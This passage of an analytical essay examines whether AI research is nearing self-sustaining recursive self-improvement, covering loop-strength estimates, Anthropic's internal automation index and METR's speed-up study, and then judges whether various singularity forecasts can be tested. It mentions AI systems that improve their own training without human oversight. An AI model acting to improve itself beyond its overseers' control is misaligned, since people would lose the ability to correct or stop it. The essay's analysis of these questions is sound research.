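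r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

where efficiency is on a logarithmic scale and research effort is a proportional gain. The result does not depend on the size of an ECI point. If Epoch halved the size of a point, each gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points, and each point would add half as much research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so r ≈ ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They estimate the last term from the relation between training compute and ECI, which gives 6.5 ECI points for each unit of log efficiency. The condition then requires each ECI point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

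The available evidence suggests that productivity rises by about 9% for each point a model's score rises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its engineers estimated a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Claude's score rose by 16 points over the same period, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Multiplying the 9% gain by the other factors in the loop gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half the level required for self-sustaining acceleration.

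Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also came from users of a different model from the one with the 16-point gain, and engineering is only part of research. These problems suggest the loop is weaker than 0.56. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would be at the threshold.

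The threshold depends on r. Forethought's central estimate of 1.4 lowers it from 15% to 11%. The paper lists one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With growth in research effort unchanged, that raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on one uncertain growth rate. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

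Strong feedback is also different from fast progress. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A laboratory could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could progress rapidly below 1 by buying more computers.

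### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

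IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, which it sampled from internal records and sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, so Anthropic was using its own product to assess that product.

The index measures automation, which need not speed up research much. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% had to follow at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's internal measures of speed also differ widely, as the Cunningham paper and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) show.

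| Measure at Anthropic | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Employees' highest estimates in informal polls, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times |
| Engineers' own estimates, April 2026 | 4 times |
| Pace of improvement on a benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |

Writing eight times as much code does not produce models eight times as fast if researchers still have to wait for experiments, or if much of the code is unimportant. The last row is closest to what the threshold models describe.

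According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its models had probably not reached the company's threshold of two years of progress in one year. Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR's report of 5 November estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate superseded the August finding of no sustained twofold acceleration, although its range still includes speeds below Anthropic's threshold.

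METR's estimate is higher than an earlier one of 1.7, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes unreleased models. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

### Separating AI from compute

A laboratory can improve its models faster by buying more computers, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. In May 2026 Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the latest jump in benchmark results. Todd also thought AI had made researchers more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

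The averages in the Cunningham paper can be used to estimate how much compute normally contributes to progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which at 6.5 points per unit of log compute adds about 10 ECI points a year. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which adds another 7. The total of 17 is close to Epoch's measured 15. If compute kept growing at that pace, algorithmic progress would have to be about three times as fast as before for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

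METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

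Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate completely. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may help only in larger training runs. In an extreme case, capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory has more compute. An automated loop on fixed hardware would then stall, even if AI had accounted for most of the recent acceleration.

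Even without that problem, a doubling of speed does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly became about twice as steep in October 2025. A single boost from better coding tools would also make the line steeper, but progress would then continue at the new rate. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the line would keep getting steeper without faster growth in compute or staff. One year of data is too little to distinguish between the two.

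### A closing loop or a widening gap

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's report as a sign that recursive self-improvement is approaching. He argues that a naive extrapolation puts the fully recursive stage less than a year away. He also places the twofold speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

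Some forecasts of this kind assume faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose that the time horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time. All the doublings together then take 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. The date would be the same whether the starting horizon was one minute or one day. Such a forecast may be right, but its date results from the assumed 10% shortening. That shortening is equivalent to p = 1.15, and the three-model calculation showed that the data constrain p poorly.

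In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tests the forecasts against data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in that work are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations or AI 2027 projected, so the gap was widening. He used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable detail.

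Mowshowitz and Naam judge AI 2027 by different quantities. The scenario looks early or late depending on whether one measures the speed of progress on checkable tasks or the length of ordinary research tasks that AI can finish. Naam's comparison is the more direct test of a time-horizon forecast, though four months at one company is a short record. It does not refute METR's finding, because AI that still needs frequent help can speed up a laboratory's progress.

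How much Naam's gap matters for the loop depends on what AI research requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that are enough to optimise algorithms from the broader ones that affect the economy. A loop could run on narrow capabilities alone if most gains came from problems whose solutions a computer can check. It would slow down if progress also required good judgment about what to work on. METR's November update included a task that requires such judgment, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

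## Do threshold accounts still predict anything?

Economists who estimate how strongly AI research feeds back on itself can turn out to be wrong, because they say which quantity has to exceed 1. Many other accounts of the singularity name no such quantity. Their supporters expect a transition, or a point beyond which nobody can foresee events, and they can keep expecting it even after the curve that first suggested it has stopped fitting the data. Critics object that such accounts no longer predict anything.

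### How a forecast can lose its content

Put as an argument, the objection is:

1. Nobody expects the infinity in the equation to happen.
2. If the critical time approaches and nothing has changed, the forecaster can refit the curve and get a later date.
3. The forecaster has not named the order parameter, the quantity that would show that the transition has happened, and can choose one afterwards.
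4. No observation therefore counts against the claim.

In a passage that Sandberg quotes, the modellers Johansen and Sornette themselves call singularities idealisations that do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition". *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* similarly treats the infinity as a possible sign of profound change.

The second step has already happened at least once, when Johansen and Sornette added thirty years of data and their singularity date for world population moved from 2034 to 2062. Sandberg adds that the choice of curve is open to bias, because people who believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one.

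Robin Hanson raised the third point in the 1998 email debate about Vinge. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, but said it was unclear which measure of progress Vinge meant. If Vinge meant growth in world product, the claim faced an immediate problem, because processors had been getting faster for decades without a matching rise in growth. In a Substack essay, Elias raises the same difficulty about the singularity itself. Civilisation has been changing unpredictably for a long time, and he finds no distinct point at which this began or will begin.

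Without an agreed measure, "singularity" can refer to very different dates. Sandberg describes a study in which D. J. LePoire fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and found that their centre fell in 1925, so if the singularity is an inflexion point, physics has already passed one. Gerald Hawkins extrapolated from five "mindsteps" in human thought and arrived at 2053.

Even a single date can stand for opposite outcomes. P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time* reproduces a re-analysis of the milestone data that treats the singularity as the point after which global evolution slows down. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen says that at the fitted date either something qualitatively new begins or growth levels off and the hyperbola was wrong. He calls the date "a phase transition marker, not a physical prediction".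 Since no real quantity can follow a hyperbola to infinity, one of these two things has to happen, so saying that one or the other will happen rules out nothing.

Pedersen's more informative finding about the data is that benchmark scores, the amount of AI output a dollar buys and the intervals between releases all followed straight lines. Only the number of papers about "emergence", the unexpected appearance of new abilities in AI models, pointed to a finite date.

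The third step weakens testability the most, because a forecaster who gives up the infinity and the date can still make a testable claim by saying what should change. Nordhaus did this with his six predictions for economic statistics, four of which had the wrong sign.

### The part of the curve before the critical time

Sandberg replies that a model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on how it might break down in future. Newton's theory of gravity gives an infinite force at zero distance, yet it predicts the orbits of the planets so precisely that astronomers could detect a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, about one eighty-fourth of a degree. Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* uses the Mercury case as the standard for a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong.

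The comparison with gravity only partly supports the growth models. Planets never come near the point where Newton's formula gives an infinite force, and nobody uses the theory to forecast what happens there. But Johansen and Sornette are mainly interested in what happens near the critical time, where they expect their equation to fail.

They exempt the last 80 years before the critical time, which they counted as part of the transition. Those years make up only 4% of the period they studied, but they include more than half of the population doublings on the simple hyperbola N = C/(t_c − t), with t_c in 2052. On that curve, population doubles 4.7 times between the year 0 and 1972, and another 6.3 times between 1972 and 2051.

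Sandberg's reply succeeds when the curve predicts new data better than simple alternatives do, up to a boundary the modeller set beforehand. But the claim that something important happens at the boundary needs separate evidence. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* concedes that the theory is mainly phenomenological, meaning that it describes the shape of the growth without a well-understood mechanism, and that researchers often apply the same mathematics to systems that behave very differently.

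Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that a change from one exponential growth rate to a faster one produces a period of faster-than-exponential growth. But such periods are also common in financial markets, where bubbles usually cause them. Sornette's formula is easier to test in markets than in world history, because everyone can see whether the price has crashed. Johansen and Sornette named no equivalent of the price for society as a whole.

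### Saying in advance what would count as failure

Runchey proposes using Sornette's formula on METR's time horizons. If H is the logarithm of the horizon, then

H = A + B(t_c − t)^m + oscillations

The forecaster predicts a range of dates for t_c, an exponent m between 0 and 1, and oscillations that speed up as t_c approaches. In financial crashes, Sornette's group found oscillation frequencies between about 6 and 8, which make each cycle 2.2 to 2.9 times shorter than the last. If AI progress had a slow patch 24 months before t_c, the next would come 8 to 11 months before t_c, and the one after that 3 to 5 months before t_c. The predicted exponent and oscillations could both be proved wrong before the date arrives.

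Runchey says METR has never stated what would make it abandon exponential growth rather than change the doubling time. The criticism is fair, because METR's doubling times range from 89 to 196 days depending on where the series starts. Runchey has not fitted the formula himself, and he thinks the series is too short to estimate its seven constants. But he promises to drop the hypothesis for this measure if, within twelve months, a competent analyst finds that m is outside the range or that there are no oscillations.

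However, Runchey misreads part of the formula when he describes t_c as the date at which the horizon stops being finite. With m between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the horizon reaches the finite value A at t_c, as in the fit to the Dow, so the horizon is still finite then. If the horizon became infinite under the growth equation, its logarithm would rise as −ln(t_c − t)/(p − 1), which corresponds to m = 0. A fit that confirmed Runchey's hypothesis would therefore be evidence against an infinite horizon.

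When he claims that the model fails if its date range passes, he also assumes that nobody refits it. A published deadline helps only if the forecaster treats a refitted model as a new forecast.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers five tests that need no curve.

| Test | Sign that AI is an ordinary technology | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple scaling models keep predicting performance | They fail abruptly in many fields |
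| Self-improvement | People oversee the improvements | AI systems materially improve their own training or use without oversight |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | These limits disappear |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

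These tests at least specify what to observe. But only the last has a time scale, none has a numerical threshold, and Makrehchi gives no rule for when they disagree. He also concludes that history contains phase transitions but no true singularities. His examples include writing, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, all of which societies eventually absorbed. Historians live in societies that survived, so this standard would make a past singularity very hard to find.

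Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that evidence can settle the debate. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether progress will be exponential, steady or stagnant. In their view, the available answers cannot be proved scientifically.

This goes too far for the third question, because particular forecasts can fail even if final proof is impossible. Fisher and Severini give an example. In 2005 Modis fitted a logistic curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at about 72%. Modis called the forecast notional, but it was specific enough to test, and American internet use has since reached about 92%.

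The threshold in r, the returns to AI research, also allows a precise conditional forecast. Existing estimates leave open whether a fully automated loop on fixed hardware would accelerate, but running one would quickly settle the question. Epoch's estimates of r for image recognition range from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling of software efficiency took one month and researchers did not duplicate one another's work, the fifth would take two months at the low end of that range and six days at the high end. A defender of the threshold account could still blame a slow result on a shortage of computers for experiments, so the forecast should include an estimate of that bottleneck before the loop starts.

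### The prediction horizon

Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". Elias objects that this is a much weaker condition than a singularity. Scientists discard models whenever a rival predicts better or a simpler explanation turns up.

In a 1998 reply to Vinge, Nick Bostrom separated three claims: technical progress will become extremely fast, superhuman intelligence will exist, and nobody can predict what follows. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether it would be a singularity if only the first two came true. He considered this a question about words, but worth settling so that people did not misunderstand one another.

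Bostrom doubted the third claim, that knowledge of the later world is unobtainable, even if the first two were true. This is much stronger than the claim that people lack such knowledge now. Anyone who believed the third claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because present actions would have no foreseeable effects.

He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he expected economic reasoning to explain some of their behaviour. He thought the builders could influence the values of the first superintelligence, and that the world would then settle into a state that satisfied those values. These examples show that a superintelligence is not necessarily unpredictable. They are weaker as forecasts, since the last one assumes that the builders make no serious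 mistake about values.

Sandberg credits Bostrom and Yudkowsky with identifying three main groups of singularity claims: accelerating change, a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion. The first two conflict over forecasting, since Kurzweil extrapolates trends to 2045 and Vinge expects extrapolation to break down. If simple curves kept predicting AI performance for another twenty years, that would support Kurzweil's method and count against Vinge's horizon. Under Makrehchi's forecasting test, the same result would be a sign that AI is an ordinary technology, even if the successful curve were a hyperbola.

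Failed forecasts alone do not show that a horizon is near because, as Sandberg notes, experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. A test would have to check whether forecasts that look equally far ahead have become less accurate over time. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 does not help with such a test, because it dates the arrival of superhuman intelligence and does not measure predictability.

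### Hamacher's measurable horizon

Hamacher's 2006 model of supply and demand makes a horizon measurable. Sandberg reports that Hamacher thought the equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil were too coarse because they left out coordination, competition and resource allocation. In Hamacher's market, producers respond to the last price.

Suppose producers bring a quantity q_t to market. Buyers pay a price that depends on this quantity, and producers use that price to choose the next quantity:

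p_(t+1) = D(q_t)

q_(t+1) = S⁻¹(p_(t+1))

Here D(q) is the price buyers will pay for a quantity q, S(q) is the price at which producers will supply it, and S⁻¹ converts a price into a quantity. Together the equations give the rule q_(t+1) = F(q_t).

Each round multiplies a small error in q by the slope of F. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of that slope's absolute value. Errors die out if λ is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive.

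With textbook supply and demand curves, buyers always pay less for a larger quantity and producers always supply more at a higher price, so F slopes downwards everywhere. The market then settles down, alternates between two states or swings more and more widely, but it does not become chaotic, because chaos requires a curve that changes direction. Goods that depend on a network can have such a curve, because few people will pay much for a telephone when nobody else has one. The price that buyers will pay first rises with the number of users, then falls as only the least interested people remain.

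For example, the rule F(q) = aq(1 − q), with q between 0 and 1, has this shape, though Hamacher chose different curves.

| Value of a | Behaviour of the market | λ per round | What happens to a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Settles at 0.6 | −0.69 | Halves each round |
| 3.2 | Alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 | −0.92 | Shrinks by 60% a round on average |
| 4 | Chaotic | 0.69 | Doubles each round on average |

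In the chaotic market, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 6.6 rounds. Measuring the starting quantity a hundred times more precisely extends that time to about 13.3 rounds. An economist could estimate λ from a long series of prices, work out how soon forecasts should become useless, and compare the result with actual forecasts. If the forecasts regularly stayed accurate well beyond that point, the model would be wrong.

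This horizon has much more predictive content than Vinge's, but it stays about seven rounds ahead, moving forward as each round brings new data, so it is not an event. Much also remains predictable beyond the horizon. For almost any starting point, the quantity in the chaotic market exceeds 0.9 in about a fifth of all rounds, so a forecaster can predict that frequency without being able to predict what will happen in round 50.

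The horizon would have to shorten to come closer to Vinge's claim. Sandberg reports that prediction horizons became more likely when Hamacher varied the curves to imitate one technology replacing another. Faster rounds would also shorten the horizon. If each round took a month instead of a year, seven rounds would last seven months instead of seven years. The claim would then be testable, because it would be false if forecasts of a given accuracy kept lasting equally long while technology changed faster.

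*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models innovations that spread between technologies, each of which reinforces the growth of others. The model can produce chaotic cycles of boom and bust without a takeoff. A future that is hard to predict may therefore be one in which progress stalls, as in an "AI winter", when interest in AI and funding for it collapse.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

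Forecasts about society, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can affect their own accuracy, because people read them and respond. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses this example to distinguish two events. The technological singularity is a threshold in AI development. The "social singularity" is an upheaval that occurs when people expect that threshold and react strongly enough to change how AI is developed, used or regulated. The social singularity can therefore happen before the technological one. A forecast of the technological singularity can even prove false because it mobilised people to prevent the event.

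Fisher and Severini describe the opposite effect. States and companies that believe artificial general intelligence is inevitable have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do. Fisher and Severini argue that if it becomes inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge had already listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces leading to a singularity.

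Suppose a threshold would arrive in 2040 if nobody forecast it, and an influential forecaster announces 2030. The announcement might start a race that brings the threshold forward to 2035, or alarm governments into delaying it until 2045. The forecast is wrong in both cases. Someone who sees only that the threshold arrived in 2045 cannot tell whether the forecaster had a bad model or gave an effective warning.

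Forecasters can excuse any missed date by claiming that the forecast led people to change course. This excuse is fair only if there is evidence that people reacted to the forecast before events departed from it, and that their reaction was large enough to explain the difference. The doomsday equation does not meet this standard, since population growth peaked only three years after its publication. Sealing the forecast would avoid most of the problem, but nobody could then act on its warning. Forecasters could instead publish one date for unrestricted development and another for development under specified restrictions, which would keep the warning and still allow the forecast to be tested.

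Events in September 2026 show how both effects can operate at once. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and politicians began to discuss strict federal oversight. On the day Coxon published his warning, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow.

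Jedlička gives no measure of how much redirection makes a reaction a social singularity, so it is unclear whether these events would qualify. His account also rules out few outcomes. A social singularity might stop AI development, fail to prevent the technological singularity, or strengthen the existing order after governments suppress it. He regards its timing and character as hard to predict and aims to widen the range of plausible futures, which is useful for planning but reduces the account's predictive content.

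His claim about the order of events is easier to test. Suppose someone decided in advance that a binding limit on training new models would count as redirection. If AI then passed the technological threshold without such a limit, the social singularity would not have come first.

### Declarations that the singularity has begun

Some prominent people in the AI industry have said that the singularity is already under way. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as saying on 23 February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

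Neither sentence contains a measurement. If the two men were using the same criterion, AI crossed the horizon between February and June 2025, but neither man says what caused the crossing.

The metaphor makes the claims harder to check. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and a traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing special. Taken literally, Altman's first clause means that AI development can no longer turn back. Current progress, however fast, could not establish this, but a lasting halt caused by a law, a war or a technical dead end would refute it. Vinge used the black hole differently, to describe a future that people outside it cannot see.

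Altman's second clause is easier to assess if "takeoff" means self-sustaining acceleration, which requires a feedback strength above 1. In September 2026, fifteen months after his statement, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback strength at about 0.56. Their estimate is very rough, but it does not support the claim. If "takeoff" only means unusually fast progress, the later measurements at Anthropic make the claim more plausible, but fast progress need not lead to a singularity.

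Klainerman interprets the event horizon as the arrival of a system that can improve itself autonomously, and argues that AI has not reached it. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve finds better algorithms, including some for training the language model it runs on. Klainerman accepts that these systems improve some of the components their performance depends on, but finds no self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence in any of them.

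His standard, which observers could check, is a system that keeps improving with only computing resources, power and data, and without continuing human intervention. He also asks how optimisation could produce new concepts such as calculus or general relativity. This is a reasonable doubt about how far AI could go, but the returns threshold does not require such breakthroughs, because a loop could accelerate for some time through many ordinary improvements in efficiency.

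Klainerman's own forecast has a weakness too. He expects that "for the foreseeable future" people will remain responsible for major AI improvements that need new ideas or fundamental design changes. An AI system that made such a change on its own would count against the forecast, but people would have to agree on what is fundamental, and he sets no date by which they could judge the forecast correct.

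Elias shows that whether a singularity has begun depends heavily on the criterion. If a singularity means technical growth beyond human control, he thinks one could argue that it happened long ago, since neither individuals nor societies fully control what they create. He suggests asking whether technology would keep working and improving if everyone disappeared. By that standard, the singularity has not begun, because data centres would rust and factories would stop.

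### Five formulations compared

The table gives the record up to late 2026. The two kinds of horizon share a row because neither has both a time and a measure. Vinge gives only a time window for his, and Hamacher gives only a measure.

| Formulation | What it forbids | By when | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated hyperbola (Von Foerster and colleagues) | A lasting fall in the growth rate of world population before the critical time | November 2026, or 2032 at the end of its error range | Failed. Growth peaked in 1963, and the population in 2024 was 89% below the curve |
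| Growth modes (Hanson) | A smooth rise in growth with each doubling of output, in place of long steady periods and sudden jumps | Growth of about 5.5% a year by 2020; a new mode probably this century | Growth has been closer to 3 or 4%. No new mode has appeared |
| Critical point (Johansen and Sornette) | Continuation of the present era beyond the critical time, without a measure of what would count as continuing | 2052 ± 10 | The population curve is already far too high, and the fitted date has moved later. Nobody can score the transition itself without an order parameter |
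| Horizon (Vinge, Hamacher) | Vinge: reliable forecasts of life after superhuman intelligence. Hamacher: forecasts that outlast the limit set by λ | Vinge: 2005 to 2030. Hamacher: no date | Vinge's window is still open. Hamacher's model gives no dated singularity to score |
| Returns threshold (Forethought) | With r above 1, full automation, fixed hardware and no bottleneck: doublings of software efficiency that take longer and longer | No date; within months of full automation | Untested, because no laboratory has fully automated its research. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 |
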